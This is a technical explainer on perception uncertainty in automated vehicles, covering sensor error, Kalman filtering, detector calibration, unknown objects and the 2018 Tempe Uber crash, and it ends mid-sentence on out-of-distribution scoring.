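# Uncertainty in automated driving: measurement error, unknown objects and unpredictable road users

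## What an automated vehicle must perceive and predict, and what an open context is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle without a human driver supervising it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes in that task steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. Some of the work takes milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and some takes seconds, such as judging whether to enter a gap in traffic.

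Automated vehicles already carry passengers. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reported well over 100 million fully autonomous miles in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and, by its own figures, a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations require manufacturers to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human and poses no unreasonable risk.

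Much of the difficulty in showing this would remain even if no part ever broke. The vehicle measures its surroundings with error and encounters things its developers never listed, and the right action often depends on what other road users will do in the next few seconds.

### From the sensors to a planned path

Driving software commonly divides the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surrounding objects and road. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. Autoware, an open-source driving stack, publishes the messages that pass between its components, so readers can inspect them.

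The inputs appear in Autoware's *Perception*: a cloud of points from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), camera images, objects that the radars have already picked out, a map, and the vehicle's own position and speed. Detection finds objects in the data of one moment. Tracking gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Prediction combines the tracked objects with the map and proposes future paths, each with a probability. (Autoware files prediction under perception, but the order of work is the same.)

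The planner receives a record for each object. The record contains the probability that the object exists and probabilities for its class, which is one of twelve labels, including car, pedestrian, animal, hazard and "unknown". It also contains the object's shape, position, velocity and acceleration. Position, velocity and acceleration each have a covariance, which measures how far the true value may lie from the estimate. Each predicted path has a confidence value.

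Two further outputs do not require the system to identify what an object is. One is the set of lidar points that come from obstacles. The other is an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and gives the probability that each cell holds an obstacle. Cells that the sensors cannot see count as unknown, since somebody could step out of them. For both outputs, developers still had to decide by hand what counts as an obstacle. Autoware's *Perception component design* sensibly treats cardboard and trash cans as road debris to recognise, and does not count newspapers, plastic bags, smoke or splashing water as obstacles.

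The planner receives all this along with the vehicle's own position, speed and acceleration, and it passes a trajectory, a sequence of positions over time, to the controls. In this design the planner has no other information about the road, so if an object is missing from all of perception's outputs, it will treat the space the object occupies as free.

Newer systems replace many of the hand-written parts with learned ones, and the steps become less clearly separated. In Waymo's design, one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. A second, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this model can contribute a signal to turn round even though the lanes beside the fire may be physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both networks to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories,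 which a separate validation layer then checks. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the vision-language part as close to what Tesla and Wayve describe, and Waymo's system as a hybrid because it also has the sensor-fusion network. The parts exchange learned numerical codes that engineers can't read directly, but the system still produces explicit objects and road elements, partly for the validation layer to check. Autoware has moved in the same direction, and its *Planning* documentation describes a learned planner that can replace the rule-based modules without changing the component's outputs. The chain of steps is therefore still a fair description of what the vehicle has to work out, even where the code is no longer organised that way.

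Errors in sensing and interpretation also carry through to the vehicle's actions. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, describes how sensors with physical limits observe an unpredictable environment, imprecise algorithms interpret their noisy data, and the vehicle acts on the result. Its action then changes what other drivers do, which the sensors must then observe.

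### Fifty kilometres an hour, forty metres

Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h along a city street, with something in its lane 40 m ahead. Suppose that half a second passes between the first usable sensor reading and the start of braking, and that the car then slows at 6 m/s². Fifty kilometres an hour is 50 ÷ 3.6, or about 13.9 m/s. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the car needs

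v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 12 ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m

to stop. It comes to rest 17 m short of the thing, whatever the thing is.

The car covers this 17 m margin in about 1.2 seconds, so the system has at most that long to establish whether something is there and whether it warrants a stop. If the car begins to react only 15 m from the object, it is still travelling at about 35 km/h when it hits. On a slippery road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², stopping takes 39 m, which uses up the margin even if the software works correctly. The system also can't safely brake at once for every doubtful reading, because a hard stop for a plastic bag is dangerous when another car is close behind. The calculation applies only to a stationary object. If a pedestrian is crossing the lane, the right response depends on where she will be in two seconds.

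### What an operational design domain leaves open

A manufacturer states an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it designed the system to drive, so the car doesn't have to cope with every road. Under the EU regulation, these conditions may include environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, gives a similar list for the draft UN text: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and the traffic context. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* includes a proposal that developers also describe how often they expect rare elements, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

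An ODD of "dry urban streets by day" excludes snow, darkness and motorway speeds, but it doesn't limit what may be standing 40 m ahead or what that thing may do next. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) tried to list what a self-driving car must be able to handle. Their objects include funeral processions, street dining, farm animals, cargo spilled in traffic and low-flying aircraft. Their events include civilians directing traffic, people crossing mid-block, attacks on the vehicle, and some residents' use of chairs to reserve parking spaces. Nearly all of these can occur on a dry city street at noon. Koopman and Fratrik think that any such list is unlikely to be complete, and that confining the car to a mapped area is far from enough to make validation tractable.

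Even if a manufacturer excludes, say, wrong-way drivers from the ODD, as the EU definition seems to allow, a car that meets one at 50 km/h has left its ODD and must still respond within a second or two. Waymo (2026) published a simulation, which starts from a real event, of its car evading a wrong-way driver. An ODD works for conditions that an operator can check before the trip, or that change slowly enough for the car to pull over. Operators can keep a fleet in the depot when snow is forecast, but they have no similar way to avoid the people and objects that enter the street.

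The drafters of the UN rules ran into the same problem when defining "other road users". In May 2026, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, experts considered a proposal to include animals in the term. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group deferred the question to a July session. A later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers any entity that uses the public road, including "sentient entities" such as children and animals that cannot be expected to respond predictably. That wording is broad enough to be safe, but developers can learn very little from it about what to put in a test plan.

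### The open context

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2024) call such an environment an open context. Their paper, *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, by Bosch engineers and in circulation since 2019, defines it by two properties. First, an open context has infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects, so nobody can describe it completely in formal terms. Second, it evolves, so characteristics and interactions that nobody has seen before can appear suddenly, including after the manufacturer has released the vehicle. For example, a road authority might replace a sign with a new design, or delivery robots might start crossing the street.

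Developers therefore have to work from a finite selection of what they expect to be relevant. Poddey and colleagues point out that this selection depends on the vehicle's sensors as well as on the road. Metal structures beside the carriageway matter a great deal to a car with radar, while heat radiation may not matter at all to a car without a heat sensor. The selection also depends on the vehicle's purpose, which rests on expectations that people hold but have never stated.

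The paper does little to prove its claim that there are "infinitely many" possible situations, and its argument doesn't require a claim that strong. A street with a finite number of possible situations would cause the same problem if there were too many for anyone to write down and the number kept growing.

A more practical objection, that the car needs no complete list because it can brake for anything solid in its lane, is partly right, and Autoware applies this idea with its unlabelled obstacle points. But braking for solid objects is not enough. The newspaper and the sheet of cardboard look alike at 40 m, the burning vehicle calls for a detour even though the lane is clear, and a car cannot predict where a thing will go without some notion of what kind of thing it is.

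### Three kinds of uncertainty

In the city street scene, the vehicle faces several kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish them using an imaginary universe that contains only two planets, both perfect point masses. If the planets' starting positions and velocities are known, Newton's laws give every future position exactly. One can also model the planets without Newton's laws, by recording their positions on many occasions and tabulating how often each planet appears in each region of space.

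Under the second model, a planet's position at a given instant is a matter of chance. This is aleatory uncertainty, the randomness that remains under a given probabilistic model however much data one collects. If the planets have uneven surfaces and lumpy interiors, Newton's laws still hold, but the point-mass calculation is slightly off. The astronomer knows this is because she lacks the mass distribution. Her uncertainty is epistemic, a known lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. The table of positions also has epistemic uncertainty, since frequencies from a finite number of observations only approximate the true ones. Finally, the planets begin to move in a way that neither model allows, because there is a third planet. Until then, the astronomer's uncertainty was ontological, meaning that her models left out something relevant without her knowing it.

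An example of aleatory uncertainty is whether a particular pedestrian standing at the kerb will step out, when 2% of such pedestrians do in the developers' model and the model gives no way of telling which ones. The 2% figure also carries epistemic uncertainty. If it rests on 10 cases out of 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to a little over 3.5%, and another 5,000 observations would narrow the range.

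Burton recounts a real case of ontological uncertainty. Volvo began testing its automated driving systems in Australia in 2017, after training them to recognise deer and elk and predict their paths. The systems could not cope with kangaroos, which are involved in 90% of the country's collisions between vehicles and animals. The engineers presumably knew about kangaroos, but the model did not include them, and Gansch and Adee locate ontological uncertainty in the model.

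They also give a small numerical example of a camera whose software can report only a car, a pedestrian or nothing. The analyst assumes that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else, and this split is the aleatory part of the uncertainty. The software misses 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and 70% of the unknown objects. The analyst reserves some further probability for her doubts about how well it tells cars from pedestrians, which is the epistemic part. Overall, the software misses about 11% of objects (0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the unknown objects account for nearly two thirds of those misses, though they are only a tenth of all objects. The inputs are invented, and the printed probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so the result only illustrates how objects missing from a short class list can account for most of the misses.

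The example also shows that the boundaries between the kinds of uncertainty are not sharp. Once the analyst has written "unknown: 10%", her ignorance is no longer complete, and ontological uncertainty has started to become epistemic. But she has no data from which to estimate that 10%, whereas she does have data on how often the software misses cars. Gansch and Adee admit that this boundary is hard to draw. Their rule of thumb is that an inaccurate model points to epistemic uncertainty and an incorrect one to ontological uncertainty, with the engineer's surprise as a rough guide to which kind she has met. The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. The two planets are random under the table but not under Newton's laws, and a model that took account of which way the pedestrian is looking might remove some of the apparent randomness.

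Gansch and Adee keep the third kind of uncertainty separate because more data of the same sort does not remove it. Ten million more pictures of cars and pedestrians will make the estimated error rates for cars and pedestrians more precise, but someone still has to notice that kangaroos are missing from the model and add them. In an open context, nobody can claim to have added every such object.

### Verification and validation

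In an open context, validating a system is different from verifying it. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it is acceptably safe and fit for its purpose in the real world. Poddey and colleagues describe verification as a comparison between things that people could, at least in principle, write down in full. Validation lacks one side of that comparison, a complete list of which combinations of vehicle, purpose and environment are acceptable. No such list exists, and it would be unmanageable if it did. They imagine an all-knowing observer who could supply it, which would reduce validation to verification because engineers could look up whether a vehicle was acceptable.

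Suppose the specification for the car on the city street requires it to detect every car and pedestrian at 40 m and to stop before reaching them. For verification, the test team runs a thousand trials with parked cars and dummies, and the car passes them all. Then a kangaroo stands in the lane, the software reports no object, and the car drives on at 50 km/h with every component working as its makers intended. Safety engineers call this shortcoming a functional insufficiency, because it can cause harm although nothing has broken. The kangaroo is the triggering condition that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The EU regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for those caused by insufficiencies such as a missed detection. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with the latter.

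Burton similarly distinguishes verification, which checks whether the implementation is safe within its defined domain, from validation, which checks whether the developers understood that domain well enough. A thousand more trials with dummies would not show whether they had. The UN drafters seem to have accepted this. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record, the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the new rules explained that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

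## Measurement error in position, speed, class and existence

In the street scene with something in the lane 40 m ahead, the car has at most 1.2 seconds to determine what is there before it must brake. Its sensors record brightness values and echoes, and software infers from them that, for example, a pedestrian is 40 m away and walking left, with some error at every step.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

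A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. It measures angles finely, and it is the only one of the three sensors that detects colour, which the car needs for traffic lights and brake lights. It does not measure distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers 25 pixels at 40 m, and so does an object half as wide at 20 m. To estimate distance from one camera, the software has to make an assumption, such as that the road is flat or that the object has a certain width. If it assumes a car is 1.8 m wide when it is really 2 m wide, it will place a car 40 m away at 36 m. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) puts the typical error of single-camera distances at 15–30%.

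Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. Light takes about 270 nanoseconds to travel 40 m and back, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Good units are accurate to centimetres, by day or night. Their measurements become sparse at long range because the beams fan out. According to Huang, a lidar with 128 beams places only a few points on a vehicle 200 m away.

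Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes. The change in the echoes' frequency also gives an object's speed towards or away from the sensor in a single reading. Radar gives almost no information about sideways speed, so a pedestrian crossing straight in front of the car produces a reading much like that of a post. It also measures angles coarsely, which makes it hard to tell which lane a distant object is in.

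Rain and fog scatter laser light. Huang, who argues for camera pairs, cites another study in which the share of valid lidar data fell to 40% in heavy rain and 20% in fog, while a pair of cameras kept 70% in both. Rain and fog degrade radar only slightly. Cameras work poorly in darkness and when a low sun or oncoming headlights overexpose part of the image. Reflections affect all three sensors. A wet road reflects headlights into the camera, glass lets laser pulses through, and dark paint returns few of them. A radar echo that bounces off a guard rail on its way back can register as a vehicle where the road is empty.

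### Wrong state, wrong class, missed object, false object

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the lane 40 m ahead. If the perception system reports her at 43 m, or as standing still, it has made a state error, which is an error in position, size or speed. If it reports a cyclist, it has made a class error by confusing two classes it knows (objects that belong to none of its classes are a separate problem). If it reports nothing, it has missed an object. If it reports a pedestrian when the lane is empty, it has produced a false object.

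The planner can allow for most of these errors. It can leave a wider gap if an object's reported position is uncertain, and it can prepare for both a cyclist and a pedestrian if the class is in doubt. A false object causes a needless slowdown or worse. A missed object gives the planner no uncertainty to allow for. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) notes that a miss leaves no trace while the car is driving.

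Developers can reduce misses by accepting more false objects. A detector proposes many boxes, each with a score, and the software discards those below a threshold. Taylor and colleagues derive a threshold from a single choice, λ, the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. If a box is real with probability p, dropping it costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when

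p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ).

Someone who accepts nine false alarms per avoided miss keeps every box with at least a 10% chance of being real.

The number of false detections a system must accept to avoid misses depends heavily on the light. Taylor and colleagues set the threshold of a ready-made detector on clear days so that it missed at most 20% of the labelled objects in an image. At night the same threshold missed 28–36%. Lower thresholds brought the figure back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false objects per image, too many for a planner to brake for. The paper describes work in progress, and the detector had learned from general photographs, so a detector built for driving should do much better. Tracking also helps, since a reflection rarely reappears in a consistent place from one image to the next. But it requires waiting for a second or third sighting, and the car in the street scene has little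 time to wait.

### Distance and speed from two cameras

Two cameras side by side can measure distance by triangulation. An object appears at slightly different places in the left and right images, and this shift, the disparity, shrinks as the object moves away. For focal length f in pixels, distance B between the cameras and disparity d, the distance is Z = fB ÷ d. If the disparity has an error of σ pixels, the distance has an error of about

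Z² × σ ÷ (f × B),

a formula that *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, also gives.

In Huang's example, a pair of cameras mounted on a truck has f = 2,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m, so an object 40 m away has a disparity of 15 pixels. If the software can match the two images to within a quarter of a pixel, the error in distance is 1,600 × 0.25 ÷ 600, or 0.67 m. At 80 m the error is four times as large, 2.7 m, and at 200 m, where the disparity is only 3 pixels, it is nearly 17 m. Huang reduces the matching error, σ, by comparing whole objects between the two images instead of single pixels, which pools the evidence from hundreds of pixels, but the error in distance still grows with the square of the distance.

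A distance error of 0.67 m at 40 m is small compared with a car's margin of 17 m, but it causes a large error in speed, which a camera pair has to calculate from changes in distance. With two frames 0.1 s apart, both distances are uncertain, so the error in their difference is √2 × 0.67 m, or 0.94 m. Dividing by 0.1 s gives a speed error of about 9 m/s, or 34 km/h, so the camera pair cannot distinguish a parked car from one that is driving away using this measurement.

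Using more frames greatly reduces the error. If the software fits a straight line to 11 frames spread over one second, the error in the line's slope is 0.67 ÷ √1.1, or about 0.64 m/s (1.1 is the sum of the squared time differences from the middle frame). This holds only if the errors in the 11 frames are independent, and collecting the frames takes one of the 1.2 seconds that the car has. The fit also assumes that the object moved steadily. If a pedestrian stopped 0.3 s ago, most of the 11 frames still show her walking.

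A subtler error in speed arises when the tracker doesn't measure the same point on the vehicle each time. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* warns against tracking the centre of a detected region, because shadows, overlaps and changes of perspective shift the centre relative to the vehicle. If it shifts forward by 20 cm between frames 0.1 s apart, the measured speed is 2 m/s too high.

### The Kalman filter

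Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter in place of the line fit. It keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity, with their covariance, and repeats two steps for each new frame.

The predict step moves the estimate forward in time. In the common constant-velocity version, the new position is the old position plus velocity times elapsed time. The uncertainty grows, partly because the velocity was uncertain and partly because the object may have sped up or turned. Engineers decide in advance how much uncertainty to add for such changes.

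The update step compares the prediction with the new measurement and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P ÷ (P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 39 m with a standard error of 0.5 m, and the cameras measure 40 m with a standard error of 0.67 m. Then K = P ÷ (P + R) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.44) = 0.36, and the new estimate is 39.36 m. Its variance is (1 − K) × P = 0.16, which gives a standard error of 0.4 m, smaller than that of the prediction or the measurement. The filter corrects the velocity in the same step. The object is farther away than predicted, so the car is probably closing on it more slowly than the filter had estimated.

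With a larger allowance for changes in motion, the filter responds sooner when a pedestrian stops, but its speed estimates are noisier. Before each update, the software must also decide which detection belongs to which tracked object. If it swaps two pedestrians as they pass each other, both velocity estimates will be wrong.

### Errors that do not average out

The filter assumes that measurement errors are independent from frame to frame and centred on zero. *Cubic Range Error Model for Stereo Vision with Illuminators* (2018) notes that researchers commonly assume an unbiased disparity error. A knock to the windscreen can break this assumption by turning one camera relative to the other. A turn of 0.007 degrees shifts the disparity by a quarter of a pixel in every frame, which makes all distances near 40 m about 0.67 m too long or all of them too short, depending on the direction of the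 turn. Averaging 100 frames reduces the random error from 0.67 m to 0.07 m but leaves the bias at 0.67 m. The filter's stated covariance still shrinks, so the planner receives a wrong position with a covariance that understates the error.

The bias also causes an error in the estimated speed, because it is constant in pixels and not in metres. As the car closes from 80 m to 40 m at 50 km/h, the distance error falls from 2.7 m to 0.67 m within 2.9 seconds, which adds or subtracts about 0.7 m/s. This is as large as the random error that remains after the line fit, and adding more frames won't reduce it.

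A prototype described in *Calibration Method of the Monocular Omnidirectional Stereo Camera* (2021) had a systematic error of 5.7% and a random spread of 4.9%. Averaging 100 independent readings would reduce the spread to about 0.5% but leave the systematic error unchanged. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) concentrates on the spread, on the grounds that calibration can remove the systematic error, and leaves open whether the cameras stay calibrated. I expect keeping them calibrated to be the harder part in a car that vibrates, heats up and cools down for years. Huang's system compares camera distances with radar distances throughout the drive and corrects the drift.

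Missed objects raise the same issue, with worse consequences. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the detector misses her in every frame of one scene in a hundred, perhaps because she wears a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, and in 9.1% of frames in all other scenes. The overall miss rate is still 10% per frame (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091), but the chance of ten misses in a row is now about 1%, a hundred million times higher.

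The numbers are invented, and real detectors will fall somewhere between the two cases. I think the second case is closer to the truth, because a person's clothing and the light on her hardly change within a second. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather persists for minutes, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that test images are drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration images. A test team can't tell the two cases apart from the miss rate per frame alone. It would have to count encounters and record how often the detector missed the same person for a whole second. The value of a second sensor similarly depends on how often both sensors miss the same person at the same time.

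### How a detector estimates its own uncertainty

A Kalman filter takes the size of the measurement errors as input, and the threshold rule takes the probability that a box is real. Both figures increasingly come from the neural network that detects the objects. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to obtain them, using one camera-based detector and one lidar-based detector.

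In the simplest method, the network outputs a variance σ² beside each coordinate of a box. During training it receives a penalty of

(error)² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

If the network is 1 m off and predicted σ = 0.5 m, the penalty is 1.31. For σ = 2 m it is 0.82, and for σ = 1 m it is 0.5, the minimum. Because the penalty rises when σ is too small or too large, the network learns over many examples to predict the typical error for similar boxes. Nobody has to label the uncertainty by hand. However, the estimate reflects the training data and can be far off for inputs unlike that data.

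Ensembles are meant to catch such inputs. Engineers train several networks that differ only in their random starting points, run them all on the same scene, and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A variant that needs less computation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with a random part of it switched off. In the experiments of Beemelmanns and colleagues, with six networks or six runs, neither method worked well, and both made the detector less accurate. Part of the reason is that the software must first decide which boxes from the six outputs refer to the same object, and it merged neighbouring traffic cones where they stood close together. The result is therefore better evidence about combining boxes in crowded scenes than about ensembles in general.

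Burton (2022) warns in *Safety assurance under uncertainty* that a confidence score is not necessarily the probability of being correct, so scores from any method need to be checked against reality. In a calibrated detector, about 90% of the boxes scored near 0.9 contain real objects, and the same holds for other scores. To measure calibration error, one sorts the boxes into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of boxes that are real, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes. Suppose a detector scores 600 boxes at 0.9, of which 480 (80%) are real, and 400 boxes at 0.5, of which 220 (55%) are real. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

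The check for positions uses intervals. If the stated errors are correct and normally distributed, 90% of true positions should lie within 1.64 standard errors of the estimate, 50% within 0.67, and so on for other levels. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the gap between the expected and actual shares over all levels. For the camera detector, this average was 4.4 percentage points for position with predicted variances and 28.9 with the ensemble.

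Engineers can repair a badly calibrated detector without retraining it. They take a set of labelled scenes, measure how often boxes with each score matched real objects, and adjust the scores to fit. One method, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function to the data. Applied to each class separately, it cut the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% and the lidar detector's from 15.5% to 1.9%.

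### When the weather or the place changes

These repairs work on scenes like the ones used to make them. When Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the repaired detectors on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption at three levels of severity, the calibration error rose from 3.0% to 7.4% for cameras and from 1.9% to 7.1% for lidar. When they trained and calibrated the camera detector on streets in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the error was 5.1%.

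Their own method measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those from training, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. It brought the Singapore figure down to 3.6%, but it helped little on the corrupted camera data, where the figure fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five camera detectors, trained only on clear daytime scenes, in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average accuracy over four classes fell by at most 3% in fog, by 16–35% in rain and snow, and by 50–63% at night. The night figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a commercial developer would also train on night scenes, and because much of the fall comes from buses and trucks, of which the night images contain only 57 and 22. Accuracy at night fell by 22–34% for cars and by 35–49% for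 people. The test images come from a different dataset than the training images, which could itself lower accuracy, but the small loss in fog suggests that this matters less than darkness.

The calibration results are more instructive. The table shows three of the five detectors and the share of labelled people each one found.

| Detector | People found, clear day | People found, night | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night |
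|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 54% | 32% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59% | 39% | 20.2% | 25.6% |
| DETR | 55% | 31% | 43.8% | 57.9% |

The scores from Faster R-CNN and DETR become less trustworthy in the dark. YOLOv8m is slightly better calibrated at night than by day, but it misses two thirds of the people. Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector reports, so a detector can be well calibrated on the people it finds and still miss most of those present. Mahin and colleagues present the low calibration error as a sign of reliability, which it is for a planner deciding how much weight to give a reported pedestrian, but the planner can't use it to judge whether the lane is empty.

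### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a developmental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at 71 km/h, and the system tracked her until impact.

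| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
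| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels led to errors about motion because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its classification changed. Measurement noise can easily hide the 14 cm that a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers in a tenth of a second, but not the nearly 8 m they cover in 5.6 seconds. The system had those earlier positions but repeatedly discarded them.

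After each change of class, the software applied its assumptions about the new class. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to follow the lane. So even when a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that the pedestrian would move along the road, while she was walking across it. A steady "pedestrian" label might have let it predict her path correctly from her observed speed, but the system never gave her that label. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

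The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, which was far enough to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. With those limits and a half-second delay, a car at 72 km/h needs about 52 m to stop. By this estimate, the system could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if it had recognised the danger at any time up to about 2.8 seconds before impact.

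Uber's test car recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system checked the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator supervising the test was looking down and got no alert when the pause began. The NTSB found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alert, began to plan a gradual slowdown, and hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Full braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause would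 have cut the impact speed to about 29 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off while driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its system avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing down enough for her to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it overstates how well the system would have done.

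Technicians had recalibrated the car's sensors five days before the crash, and the system reported no fault during the trip. Burton uses the case as an example of a functional insufficiency. Of the four errors, only the missed object played no part. The system assigned the wrong class and predicted the wrong motion, and concern about false objects delayed its response.

Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it removed the one-second pause. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, which classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber did the test itself, on the crash that had prompted some of the changes. Uber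 also reported that false alarms had not increased without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), where a car needs much less distance to stop and has less need to react to a doubtful object far ahead.

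## Objects outside the classes a system was trained on

Uber's software could label the woman in Tempe "unknown", and Autoware's twelve classes include the same label. But a perception system needs a way to decide when to apply it, and a neural network trained on a fixed list of classes does not have one by default.

### Why a fixed list leaves out "none of these"

Take a network that knows cars, pedestrians and cyclists. For each object it computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the first class is

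p₁ = e^s₁ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃),

and the other two follow the same pattern. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. They add up to 100% for any object at all. If someone has dumped a sofa in the lane and its boxy outline produces these three scores, the software reports a car with 94% confidence. That figure only means that the object is probably a car if it is one of the three. A calibration check won't reveal the problem as long as the test scenes contain nothing but cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

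Developers can add a fourth class called "other", but they have to supply examples of it, and the network learns what those examples look like. Training on rubbish bins and parking meters may not help the network much in classifying a sofa as "other".

### How detectors learn to ignore things

A detector also has to find the objects, and its training more directly discourages it from detecting unknown ones. Annotators draw boxes around everything that belongs to a listed class. During training, the network proposes many boxes, and the training procedure treats those that match an annotator's box as examples of that class and the rest as background. If sofas are not on the list and a training image shows one at the kerb, the procedure penalises the network for reporting it. After enough such images, the network learns not to report sofas.

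Many detectors score each class separately, so the probabilities need not add up to one, and an unknown object such as a sofa can score low on every class. An empty patch of road also scores low on every class, and the software discards both. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) compared a standard detector's confidence scores for background regions, known objects and unknown objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background scores would have to shift by an average of 0.53 to match the scores of known objects, but by only 0.13 to match those of unknown objects.

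Lidar networks that assign a class to every point have the same weakness. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an example in which such a network labelled an armchair on the road as "road". This is a worse mistake than labelling it "car", because the planner would brake for a car, even one that was predicted to drive off, but it treats road as free space.

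### Scores for unfamiliar objects

The oldest approach to out-of-distribution detection leaves the network unchanged and computes an extra score from its outputs, meant to separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. A baseline from 2017 uses the highest softmax probability as this score and labels the object unknown if it falls below a threshold. This method misses unfamiliar objects that score above the threshold, such as a sofa that the network assigns to a known class with 94% confidence.

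The energy score, from 2020, uses information that softmax throws away. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −1, −4 and −5 give the same 94% as 4, 1 and 0, although all three are five points lower. The energy score keeps the overall level:

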